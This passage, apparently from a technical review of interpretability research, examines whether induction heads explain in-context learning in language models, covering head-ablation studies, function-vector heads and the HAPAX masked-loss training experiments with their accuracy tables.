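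Olsson and colleagues also used the ablations to make the *Harry Potter* comparison systematic. For each model, they listed how the losses on 10,000 tokens changed over the phase change and how the same losses changed when they disabled a head. They scaled the first list so that its squared entries sum to 1, then took the dot product of the two lists by multiplying the entries token by token and adding up the results. Suppose the phase change alters the losses on three tokens by −2, +1 and 0, and disabling a head alters them by +1, −0.5 and 0. The dot product is −2.5 before scaling and −1.12 after it. A negative number means that removing the head partly reverses the phase change, and they found negative numbers for induction heads.

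Feed-forward layers make such results harder to interpret. They process the heads' output, so the heads' contributions no longer simply add up. Removing a head may disrupt a later layer even if the head had no important role of its own. If a mechanism uses two heads but works reasonably well with one, removing either makes little difference, so both look unimportant.

Olsson and colleagues also found some exceptions they could not explain. In the six-layer model with feed-forward layers, removing one induction head had the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from removing the others. In the second half of training, the six-layer attention-only model developed a head that was not an induction head, yet removing it had an effect similar to reversing the phase change. The researchers concluded that induction heads are the primary source of the gain from context in small attention-only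 models, but regarded the evidence from removing heads as only suggestive for models with feed-forward layers.

They did no ablations in the larger series. A bigger model has more heads to remove, and testing each removal takes more compute. They estimated that the total compute grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so a full set of ablations for the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 10,000 times as much as one for the 13-million-parameter model. Other researchers later disabled heads in larger models and measured few-shot performance. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024), disabling induction heads lowered performance. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, disabling function-vector heads lowered it more than disabling induction heads did.

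### From literal copying to similar patterns

Olsson and colleagues used a looser form of copying to connect two very different abilities, copying repeated names and learning to translate from a few examples. A literal induction head completes the pattern "A B … A" with B. A fuzzy one would complete "A* B* … A" with B, where A* and B* only resemble A and B. If A* and B* are English words and A and B are their French equivalents, this amounts to word-by-word translation. A few-shot prompt has the same general form, since each new case resembles earlier cases and needs a similar kind of answer.

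To show that such heads exist, they presented three from their 13-billion-parameter model. All three matched prefixes on random tokens and so qualified as induction heads. One, with a prefix-matching score of 0.75 and a copying score of 0.89, did little more than copy text literally. On the *Harry Potter* passage, it predicted the repeated names and the phrase "a small son".

Another was the head with the low copying score that helped with translation. The researchers gave the model a sentence about a temple in English, then in French and German. As the model processed each translation, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next, even where the word order differed. On balance, the head contributed to the correct translation, but it did not always directly raise the probability of the right word. Olsson and colleagues guessed that later layers had to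 process its output further.

The remaining head's attention was measured on a small classification task. Each line of the prompt paired a month or colour with an animal or fruit, followed by a number for that combination of categories. "June grape" was 1, "blue pear" was 3, "July bird" was 0 and "purple frog" was 2. To label a new line correctly, the model has to combine both categories, and a line that shares one of its words may belong to a different class. On a range of similar problems, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the correct class. Attention spread evenly over lines from four equally common classes would have given about 25%.

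Olsson and colleagues suggested two reasons why one head might match both exact text and meaning. The head may carry out a general procedure that reduces to literal copying when the text repeats exactly, just as translating English into English would. Or it may copy literally when it works from the tokens themselves and match meanings when it works from the output of earlier layers, which may represent an English word and its French equivalent similarly.

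These examples make the hypothesis more plausible, but they come from a few heads that the researchers selected, so they don't show how much of the gain from context such heads supply. In the classification task, the correct number is usually already in the prompt, so the main difficulty is finding the right line to copy from. The translation example is closer to an abstractive task because the model has to produce a word that may not have appeared before, but the head's direct effect on the prediction was less clear there. Both heads also come from a trained model, so they don't show that heads could already match meanings during the phase change, when the token-loss difference jumped.

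### How strong the 2022 paper judged its evidence to be

The other two arguments were more theoretical. One starts from how the circuit works. An induction head searches earlier text for the nearest match, using it as a store of examples, so it should become more useful as the text gets longer. In a two-layer attention-only model, the only obvious alternative is a simpler kind of copying head, which one-layer models also have without the large gain from context. This is a good reason to expect induction heads to contribute something in any model, but it is weak evidence of how much they contribute in a large one.

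It is also uncertain how far the known circuit extends to other models. Induction heads in GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI, behave the same way on repeated text, but Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an early head finds a previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position, and the induction head attends to the next position.

The final argument extrapolates from small models to large ones. Every model with more than one layer went through a phase change, with about the same token-loss difference before and after it, and formed induction heads. If a different mechanism took over in large models, one might expect some sign of it in these measurements. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, reported finding potential induction heads in publicly available models, including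 GPT-2.

Olsson and colleagues also gave the best reason for doubting this extrapolation. Large models have many more heads, so they can use some of them for other mechanisms that span several layers. If all these mechanisms form during the phase change, induction heads could account for most of the jump in a small model but only a minor part of it in a large one, and the curves might look the same in both cases.

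They graded each argument separately for the claim that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and for the stronger claim that they contribute most of it. The table shows the grades for the stronger claim, with a dash where they gave none.

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jump and induction heads appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
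| Smeared keys shift the jump | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Disabling induction heads reduces the gain | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
| Some induction heads match similar patterns | – | – | Plausibility |
| The circuit should help with later tokens | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

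For the weaker claim, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rated the evidence as strong and causal in both kinds of small model, and as medium in large models, based on correlations and knowledge of the mechanism. The hypothesis was about most in-context learning in large models, where the evidence was weakest.

Olsson and colleagues were also cautious because the larger models had so few checkpoints that a coincidence in time was less surprising. New mechanisms could also have developed after the phase change while the token-loss difference stayed constant. They therefore considered the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. Some earlier research didn't fit well either. O'Connor and Andreas had found that models trained on modified text could sometimes predict better when the context contained only nouns, which is odd if the gain depends on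 matching exact sequences. Olsson and colleagues replied that the differences were small and that losses can vary between training runs.

### Later accounts of the result

Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, summarized it on the podcast AXRP (2023), saying that much of models' in-context learning seems to depend on induction heads, which form in exactly the period when a model becomes good at it. He explained in-context learning as using text far back in the prompt to predict the next token, which is close to what the token-loss difference measures. Someone who takes the term to mean learning a task from examples would read his summary as a much stronger claim.

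The term "induction head" can cause a similar confusion. The essay *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that introductions often explain the two-layer circuit and then say that induction heads may account for most in-context learning. The second statement relies on the behavioural definition, not on the circuit. According to Şahin and colleagues, researchers have widely cited the fact that induction heads appear at the same time as the loss drops as evidence that these heads underlie in-context learning more broadly.

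The result still features prominently in accounts of how models learn. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the same window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens and present the smeared-key experiment as causal evidence that forming the circuit produces the ability. They are right that changing the architecture is more informative than removing a head from a finished model. But the experiment measured the ability as a higher token-loss difference, and Olsson and colleagues did not report testing whether one-layer models with smeared keys also became better at learning tasks from examples.

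## Tests of the score against few-shot accuracy

If the token-loss difference and few-shot learning depend on the same mechanism, disabling the attention heads that produce one should damage the other. Olsson and colleagues disabled induction heads only in small models and measured only the effect on loss. Later researchers disabled heads in larger models and tested whether the models could still learn tasks from examples.

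### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova studied two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked all attention heads by prefix-matching score and disabled the top 1% or 3%, which in Llama-3-8B is about 10 or 30 of 1,024 heads. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

Half of the tasks used arbitrary patterns, so that the models would have to rely on the examples. In the repetition task, sequences such as "X H X H" have the label "Foo" and random letters have the label "Bar". The recursion task uses patterns like "V D D D", and the centre-embedding task uses patterns like "X B V B X". In a word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". Guessing gives 50% accuracy on all four tasks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of Llama-3-8B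 with ten examples in the prompt.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% induction heads disabled | Random 1% disabled | Top 3% induction heads disabled | Random 3% disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

The largest drop from disabling 1% of heads was 31.6 percentage points, on repetition. InternLM2-20B dropped less on the same task, from 88.1% to 73.4%.

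For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. This excludes the accuracy a model already has without examples. Disabling the top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B cut the benefit by 63.8% on a task of judging whether sentences are subjective, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On film reviews, the benefit fell by 113%, which means the model did worse with ten examples than with none.

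In another test, they left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. With 1% of heads blocked this way, Llama-3-8B scored 65.3% on repetition, almost as low as with the heads disabled. They concluded that the heads contribute mainly through the induction pattern, but acknowledged that other mechanisms might also support few-shot learning.

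These results seem to confirm the 2022 hypothesis for few-shot learning in larger models. But the tasks suit induction heads, because the model can often answer by copying the label of a matching example. The experiments also didn't measure the token-loss difference, so they can't show whether it follows few-shot accuracy.

### Three levels of in-context learning

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, compared the two senses of in-context learning during training. They trained a 20-layer model, saved a checkpoint every 200 steps, or about 0.8 billion tokens, and tested for three levels of ability:

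- **Loss reduction:** the model predicts later tokens better than earlier ones.
- **Format compliance:** the model gives an answer of the right kind, even if it is the wrong answer.
- **Pattern discovery:** the model works out the rule behind the examples and gives the right answer.

The prompts for the two higher levels contained lines such as "apple, January: 0" and "April, orange: 1", where the order of fruit and month determines the label. A model that answers with any number has the right format, but it counts as discovering the pattern only if the number is correct.

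The gap between early and late loss grew from the start of training. Format compliance appeared after about 1.6 billion tokens and pattern discovery after about 4 billion. Harder tasks, such as judging whether one word is the object of another, took about 8 billion. The model was therefore already using context to predict text at 1.6 billion tokens, but could not yet learn a simple classification from examples.

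The early start of loss reduction is consistent with the sudden jump in the token-loss difference. Ren and colleagues compared later text with the average over the first 50 tokens, so their measure includes the large gains a model makes within the first few words. The token-loss difference starts at position 50, so it excludes those gains.

Ren and colleagues also scored each head on how strongly it copied the tokens it attended to. In some heads this copying score rose from about step 200, but in others it began to fall around step 1,000, when pattern discovery emerged. Copying any number that follows a colon is enough to get the format right, but it often gives the wrong label. Around the same time, the model developed what they call semantic induction heads. When such a head attends to a word, it raises the probability of a related word, such as the object of a verb. They did not disable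 any heads, so the evidence shows only that these changes happened at about the same time.

### Function vectors

Few-shot learning may also depend on heads that represent the task. Todd and colleagues first found a sign of this in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They gave it many prompts with example pairs of words and their opposites, and averaged the model's internal vector at the last token of each prompt in a middle layer. When they added this average to a prompt with a new word and no examples, the model produced the opposite 24.3% of the time.

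To find the heads responsible, they compared prompts that demonstrate a task with prompts that do not:

1. Run the model on many correct prompts for task t, and average the output of head a at the last token. Call this average ā(t).
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that a prompt might read "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:". The words and the format stay the same, but the examples no longer show the rule.
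3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt p̃, replace the output of head a with ā(t), and record how much the probability of the correct answer y changes.

The head's function-vector score on that prompt is

FV(a, p̃) = P(y | p̃, output of a replaced by ā(t)) − P(y | p̃)

If the model gives "Cairo" a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.16 after the replacement, the score is 0.06. The head's overall score is the average over many prompts and tasks. It is high if the head's usual output on correct examples helps the model do the task when the examples are useless.

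The function vector for the task is the sum of ā(t) over the highest-scoring heads. Todd and colleagues used ten heads in GPT-J. With no examples in the prompt, adding the vector raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, it raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both comparisons include only questions the model answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

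Function-vector heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples. An induction head may do the same, because each answer follows a colon and the prompt ends with a colon. Todd and colleagues noticed this resemblance but found that not all the function-vector heads matched prefixes on other repeated text.

### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: four versions of GPT-2, one of Llama 2, and seven from Pythia, a family of models with public training checkpoints. They computed function-vector scores on 26 tasks and tested few-shot accuracy on 19 others, so a head could not look important just because they had selected it on the test tasks. Each prompt had ten examples.

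The induction heads were the top 2% of heads in each model by prefix-matching score, and the function-vector heads were the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups shared no heads in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Induction heads tended to be in slightly earlier layers. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for prefix-matching score, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score.

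To disable a head, Yin and Steinhardt replaced its output with its average output over their task prompts. This method, mean ablation, removes what the head contributes about a particular prompt but keeps its typical contribution. Replacing the output with zeros can give later layers inputs unlike any they receive in normal use, which may cause damage unrelated to the head's role. Yin and Steinhardt reached the same conclusions when they repeated the experiments with zeros and with the outputs of randomly chosen heads.

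Mean ablation does not solve the problem of overlap. Disabling the top 10% of heads by prefix-matching score also disables a function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for that score. If few-shot accuracy then falls, the cause could be the loss of copying or the loss of task representations.

Yin and Steinhardt therefore used ablation with exclusion. When they disabled induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score and took the next one on the list. When they disabled function-vector heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by prefix-matching score. In the model with 1,024 heads, this left the 20 strongest heads of the other kind intact, however many heads they disabled.

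### Opposite effects on accuracy and loss

Without exclusion, disabling function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than disabling induction heads, which in turn reduced it more than disabling random heads. As Yin and Steinhardt disabled more heads, up to 20% of the total, the effects of disabling function-vector heads and induction heads converged, and the two sets of disabled heads overlapped more.

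With exclusion, disabling induction heads in models with more than 1 billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads did. Disabling function-vector heads still caused a large drop. The gap between the effects of disabling induction heads and function-vector heads widened with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the effects were similar, so an experiment on small models alone could have missed the difference.

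Function-vector heads are scored by how much they help a model answer few-shot prompts, so it is not very surprising that disabling them lowers few-shot accuracy. Induction heads are chosen by where they attend on random tokens, which tests few-shot learning much less directly. Using separate tasks for selection and testing doesn't remove this asymmetry. The more informative results are that larger models could lose many induction heads with little effect on few-shot accuracy, and that disabling heads affected the token-loss difference differently.

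In models with more than 345 million parameters, disabling induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than disabling function-vector heads did, even though induction heads mattered less for few-shot accuracy. In models below 160 million parameters, neither kind affected the token-loss difference much more than random heads did. The gap between the effects of the two kinds narrowed as models grew, so *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* overstates the result when it says in one summary that function-vector heads strongly influence few-shot accuracy "but not token-loss difference".

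Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*. They studied an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model and two variants, one grown during training by copying blocks of its own layers and one that ran a block of layers twice for each prediction. They used ablation with exclusion and averaged the losses over positions 40–60 and over positions 490–510. In all three models, disabling function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more, while disabling induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more.

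Kapl and colleagues also measured how much disabling 9% of heads raised the loss at each position in the text. The increase from disabling function-vector heads largely levelled off after the early tokens, while the increase from disabling induction heads kept growing. An increase that is equal at the two positions being compared cancels in the token-loss difference. For example, if disabling function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at position 50 and 0.32 at position 500, the token-loss difference falls by 0.02. If disabling induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 and 0.20, the difference falls by 0.15, even though the loss rises less at both positions. In the ordinary model, disabling function-vector heads did raise the loss more than disabling induction heads, even late in the text. A head can therefore be important for predicting text even if disabling it has little effect on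 the score.

During training, few-shot performance improved in all three models, but the token-loss difference fell because predictions improved more at early positions than at late ones. Anyone who used the score to track few-shot learning in these models would therefore have wrongly concluded that it was getting worse. The regular checkpoints were 2,000 steps (about 4.7 billion tokens) apart, too far to show the early jump, so the decline was measured only after that jump. Each model also had only one training run.

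Induction heads mattered for few-shot learning in some models. When Kapl and colleagues disabled larger fractions of them, few-shot performance fell more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one, even with exclusion. How much a model relies on induction heads for few-shot tasks therefore depends partly on its architecture and how it was built up in training.

### Does exclusion explain the earlier result?

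Yin and Steinhardt argue that earlier experiments credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that were both induction and function-vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova chose heads by prefix-matching score alone, so the heads they disabled may have included some that also carried task representations. This could explain why Crosbie and Shutova found large drops in few-shot accuracy, while Yin and Steinhardt did not when they left the function-vector heads intact.

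The explanation is plausible, but it may not cover the whole result. In seven of Yin and Steinhardt's models, the top 2% of heads by each score have no members in common, so exclusion makes no difference to an ablation of the top 1%. Overlap could explain the drop that Crosbie and Shutova found at 1% only if some of the strongest induction heads in their models were also strong function-vector heads. This remains uncertain because Yin and Steinhardt did not test Llama-3-8B or InternLM2-20B. The tasks also differed, and labelling letter patterns as "Foo" or "Bar" may depend on induction heads even if naming a country's capital does not.

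In the letter tasks, Crosbie and Shutova blocked attention to earlier labels, colons and line breaks. This does not distinguish heads that copy labels from heads that carry a task representation. Function-vector heads also attend mostly to the answers in the examples, so the block would disrupt both kinds.

### When the heads appear in Pythia

Yin and Steinhardt then tracked both kinds of head across eight checkpoints of each Pythia model, which trained for 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared near step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Their prefix-matching scores rose sharply, then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads appeared near step 16,000, after about 34 billion tokens, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training.

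Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time as the induction heads appeared and copying jumped, and it continued to rise throughout training. On its own, this timeline would fit the 2022 account. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may contribute to the initial rise and function-vector heads to the later improvement. Their ablations can't confirm this because they were done only on fully trained models, and heads that make little difference at step 143,000 may have mattered at step 2,000. Some of the early rise could also come from new factual knowledge or from repeated labels.

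Function-vector heads may also form earlier than their scores indicate, because the score is a change in the probability of the correct answer. If a model gives "Cairo" a probability of only 0.03 after ten correct examples, the output of a single head will probably not raise that probability much. Some heads might therefore carry a weak task representation well before step 16,000, with their scores rising only as the rest of the model learns to use it. The dates are also approximate because there are only eight checkpoints for the whole of training. The order is more secure than the dates, since Kapl and colleagues also found that function-vector heads emerged later than induction heads.

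### Precursors or heads that do both

Many of the strongest function-vector heads in the finished Pythia models began as induction heads. Early in training, their prefix-matching scores were comparable to those of the heads that remained induction heads. These scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector heads that became induction heads.

They offer two conjectures. One is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this account, a model first learns to copy what followed a similar token, and some of the heads that do this later develop a more abstract way to represent the task. Individual heads changed from induction heads to function-vector heads but not the reverse, which fits this account, as does the small effect of disabling the remaining induction heads at the end of training. But some function-vector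 heads had low prefix-matching scores throughout training, so not all of them developed this way. The one-way change is also weaker evidence than it seems, because induction heads appear about 15,000 steps before function-vector heads, so heads had little opportunity to change in the other direction.

Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism. Their prefix-matching scores would then decline because their attention is split among several functions, even though they still perform induction. Yin and Steinhardt considered this less likely, because disabling function-vector heads without significant induction scores still reduced few-shot accuracy substantially. However, they spared only the top 2% of heads by prefix-matching score. Many of the heads they disabled probably still ranked well above average for prefix matching, so the result doesn't rule out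 a mixed mechanism.

The choice between the conjectures also depends on what counts as induction. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies heads that copy whole words or concepts and work in parallel with the heads that copy individual tokens. The concept-level heads are responsible for tasks such as translating single words, while the token-level heads are needed to copy nonsense. When the team disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. The prefix-matching score is measured on random tokens, so it is badly suited to finding heads that match meanings. A falling score could therefore mean that a head has moved from copying tokens to a more abstract kind of induction.

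Some evidence for this possibility comes from work on simple patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. In 2025, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between function-vector heads and "symbolic induction" heads, which continue such patterns. They conjectured that function vectors carry out symbolic induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests this idea in the language model Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector to prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 89% on ABB.

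If the vector supplies what the symbolic induction heads normally compute, the model should no longer need those heads. With seven of them disabled, accuracy stayed at 89% on ABB but fell to 65% on ABA. The vector therefore seems to replace their output completely on ABB but only partly on ABA.

If induction heads are necessary for function-vector heads to develop, a model that forms fewer induction heads should develop function-vector heads later, or not at all. Yin and Steinhardt proposed testing this by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues later tested it by training a model without credit for predicting repeated text.

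## Training a model without credit for repeated text

Barez and colleagues point out that disabling a head in a finished model shows only whether the model needs that head at that checkpoint, not whether the head's formation caused an ability to develop. The ablations in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* therefore don't show that training never needed induction heads. Likewise, even if a finished model fails without its induction heads, a model that never formed any might have learned the same tasks another way.

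In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. Early in training, some of BERT's attention heads abruptly begin to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. When Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss for attention between related words throughout training, neither change clearly occurred, and the model never learned to handle complex grammar. Changing the training can therefore reveal that one development depends on another, which no test of the finished model could have shown.

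Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about induction heads and few-shot learning in *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. They later revised the paper for EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, and retitled it *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. The revision adds control runs and a larger model, and its task counts replace those in the first version.

### Attempts to block the heads directly

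The team first tried to penalise induction heads in much the same way as Chen and colleagues had penalised grammatical attention. They added the average prefix-matching score of all the heads to the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × mean of PrefixMatching(l, h) over all heads

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. In one version, they ran repeated random sequences through the model alongside the training texts and measured the score on those sequences. The model learned to avoid the attention pattern on the random sequences, but it still used the pattern, and still copied, on natural text.

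In another version, they based the penalty on the score measured on the training texts themselves. This lowered prefix matching on both kinds of text, but the model could still repeat random sequences because its heads had learned to attend one position further along. In the sentence about the Dursleys, a head at the second "urs" would normally attend to the first "leys". Under the penalty, it could instead attend to the next token, "had". The vector at "had" may encode that the preceding token was "leys", and the head can copy that information.

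Resetting the heads worked no better. Whenever a head's prefix-matching score rose above 0.3, Şahin and colleagues replaced its weights with random ones. A 160-million-parameter model trained this way formed three times as many induction heads as usual. When they also reset the optimiser's stored information about those heads, training got stuck and prefix matching increased in every head.

Ordinary text contains so much repetition that copying is an easy way to lower the loss, and a model that loses one means of copying tends to develop another. The penalty experiment also shows that a low prefix-matching score is poor evidence that a model cannot copy. Şahin and colleagues concluded that they had to remove the incentive to copy.

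### The masking rule

The HAPAX method takes its name from *hapax legomenon*, the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model trains on ordinary text, but HAPAX masks the loss at every position where inductive copying could have predicted the token, so the model gets no credit or penalty for its predictions there. The tokens at these positions remain visible as context for later predictions.

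Write xⱼ for the token at position j. The rule masks position j if there is an earlier position i in the same context for which

(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

In other words, the token and the one before it have already appeared together in that order. Such a position is copyable, and all others are non-copyable. If U is the set of non-copyable positions and |U| is their number, the loss is

masked loss = −(1/|U|) × the sum, over t in U, of ln p(xₜ | all tokens before t)

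Take the earlier example again:

*The Dursleys had a secret, and the neighbours never asked the Dursleys about it.*

The table applies the rule from the word "the" before the second "Dursleys".

| Token | Pair it completes | Has the pair occurred before? | Does the loss count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | asked + the | No | Yes |
| D | the + D | No, because "The" is a different token | Yes |
| urs | D + urs | Yes | No |
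| leys | urs + leys | Yes | No |
| about | leys + about | No, "had" followed last time | Yes |

The model still has to predict "D", even though this token has appeared before. The rule doesn't mask single repeated tokens because an induction head can only continue a repetition that has already begun.

Under this rule, inductive copying gives the wrong answer at every position that counts toward the loss. If the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token were correct again, the position would be masked. At the second "leys", for example, copying predicts "had", but the correct token is "about". HAPAX therefore removes the reward for successful copying but keeps the penalty for unsuccessful copying.

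A model that adapted perfectly to this loss would give no probability to any token that had already followed the current one. Let C be the set of those tokens, and p the true probabilities. For any token v outside C, the best prediction is then approximately

q(v) = p(v) / (1 − p(C))

If the true probabilities after the second "leys" are 0.3 for "had" and 0.07 for "about", the ideal HAPAX model gives 0 to "had" and 0.07/0.7 = 0.1 to "about". It has learned to predict text that never repeats a pair of tokens, which affects how it responds to few-shot prompts.

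### The models and the stricter variant

Şahin and colleagues trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with 1 billion parameters, 16 layers and 128 attention heads, using the architecture and training settings of the Pythia models. Both were trained on 41.7 billion tokens of the Pile in 19,900 steps. For the HAPAX model, the rule masked 13.2 billion of these tokens, or 31.7%. The two models started from the same random weights, so any differences should come mainly from the change in the loss.

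A model could predict many of the masked tokens without copying. When "of the" appears a second time in a text, for example, the model could copy "the" from the first occurrence, but it could often predict the word from common English usage alone. HAPAX therefore also reduces training on common phrases.

However, the rule misses some near-copies. "National" with a space before it and "National" without one are different tokens, so neither counts as a repeat of the other. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter variant, Thresholded-HAPAX, which also masks pairs that resemble earlier ones. It compares tokens by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, the vectors that represent them at the model's input. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, and it is 0.84 for the two versions of "National". The variant masks a position if both tokens of its pair have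 a similarity above 0.3 to the corresponding tokens of an earlier pair.

At a threshold of 0.3, each token counts as equivalent to about four others on average. This variant masks 52.5% of all tokens, including many unrelated to copying, and Şahin and colleagues regard it as a stress test.

### How much copying remained

To measure copying, the team gave the models 1,000 sequences of 25 random tokens. Each sequence was followed by a repeat of itself without the final token, which the model had to predict. At the end of training, accuracy was 66% lower for HAPAX than for the ordinary model, and 89% lower for the stricter variant.

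A model that gets credit for fewer tokens might learn more slowly. To test this, Şahin and colleagues trained another model with the same number of masked positions in each context, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, accuracy on the random sequences was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% with random masking and 13.3% for HAPAX. The drop in copying therefore comes almost entirely from which tokens HAPAX masks rather than how many.

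HAPAX partly recovered the ability to repeat random sequences later in training, even though it received no credit for doing so. Its accuracy was 86% below the ordinary model's at step 5,000 but only 66% below at the end. When the models had to complete repeated passages from Wikipedia, however, the accuracy of HAPAX fell as training continued, which suggests that it had learned to avoid repetition in the kind of text it was trained on.

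Şahin and colleagues also tested HAPAX on 28 extractive tasks, where the answer appears in the prompt. Among the tasks with a statistically significant difference, HAPAX did worse on all but one. When the task was to pick the first of three words, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.1%, which is lower than choosing one of the three at random would give. Accuracy at finding people's names in sentences fell from 72.0% to 19.9%. The exception was picking an abstract concept from a list of five words, where accuracy rose from 45.3% to 52.2%.

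In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) independently found that credit for repeated pairs drives the formation of induction heads. They trained two-layer attention-only models with 3 million parameters and used a statistical measure of how each token affects the attention heads to find the tokens most closely linked to the induction circuit. Most of these tokens completed a repeated pair. When they gave these tokens zero weight in the loss, induction heads almost entirely failed to form in four training runs. They aimed to control a circuit through the training data, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to few-shot learning.

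### Accuracy on abstractive tasks

HAPAX reduces copying so much that it is useful for testing whether abstractive learning depends on copying. Şahin and colleagues used 34 abstractive tasks, including eight that required translating single words into English, and gave five examples in each prompt. All three models were more accurate on most tasks with five examples than with one, so they were using the examples and not relying only on what they had learned in training.

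Some tasks have so few possible answers that the correct one often appears among the examples. The team therefore ran every task again with examples that never had the same answer as the question, a condition they call target exclusion. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at the end of training.

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Stricter variant | Ordinary, target excluded | HAPAX, target excluded | Stricter variant, target excluded |
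|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 15.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 18.3 | 30.3 | 39.9 | 18.3 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 10.0 | 12.4 | 21.4 | 12.9 |
| Word translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |
| Classifying sentences or passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 | 1.1 |
| All (34) | 20.6 | 19.5 | 10.9 | 15.1 | 22.1 | 12.8 |

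With ordinary prompts, HAPAX scored about one percentage point below the baseline on average, but it did better on 13 of the 22 tasks where the difference was statistically significant. Accuracy at naming capitals rose from 29.6% to 42.3%, and accuracy at forming the past tense rose from 55.3% to 78.2%.

The ordinary model was ahead only because of the three classification tasks. Without them, it averaged 18.8% and HAPAX averaged 20.4%. HAPAX did very badly on tasks with few labels. Its accuracy was 5.6% on classifying news stories by topic, compared with 32.7% for the ordinary model, and 1.4% on matching musicians with one of four instruments, compared with 23.9%.

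The masking rule can explain these failures. In a few-shot prompt, the same token, such as a colon, often comes before every answer. If one of the examples is labelled "positive", the colon and "positive" form a pair that HAPAX has already seen and has learned not to complete again. When judging whether a text was positive or negative, HAPAX scored 17.4%. Guessing between the two labels would give about 50%, so the model must often have given neither.

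### What target exclusion does to the comparison

With target exclusion, HAPAX's accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model, and HAPAX did better on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was significant. Şahin and colleagues think this suggests that some of the ordinary model's accuracy on standard prompts came from copying labels. They are probably right, but target exclusion has a bias of its own.

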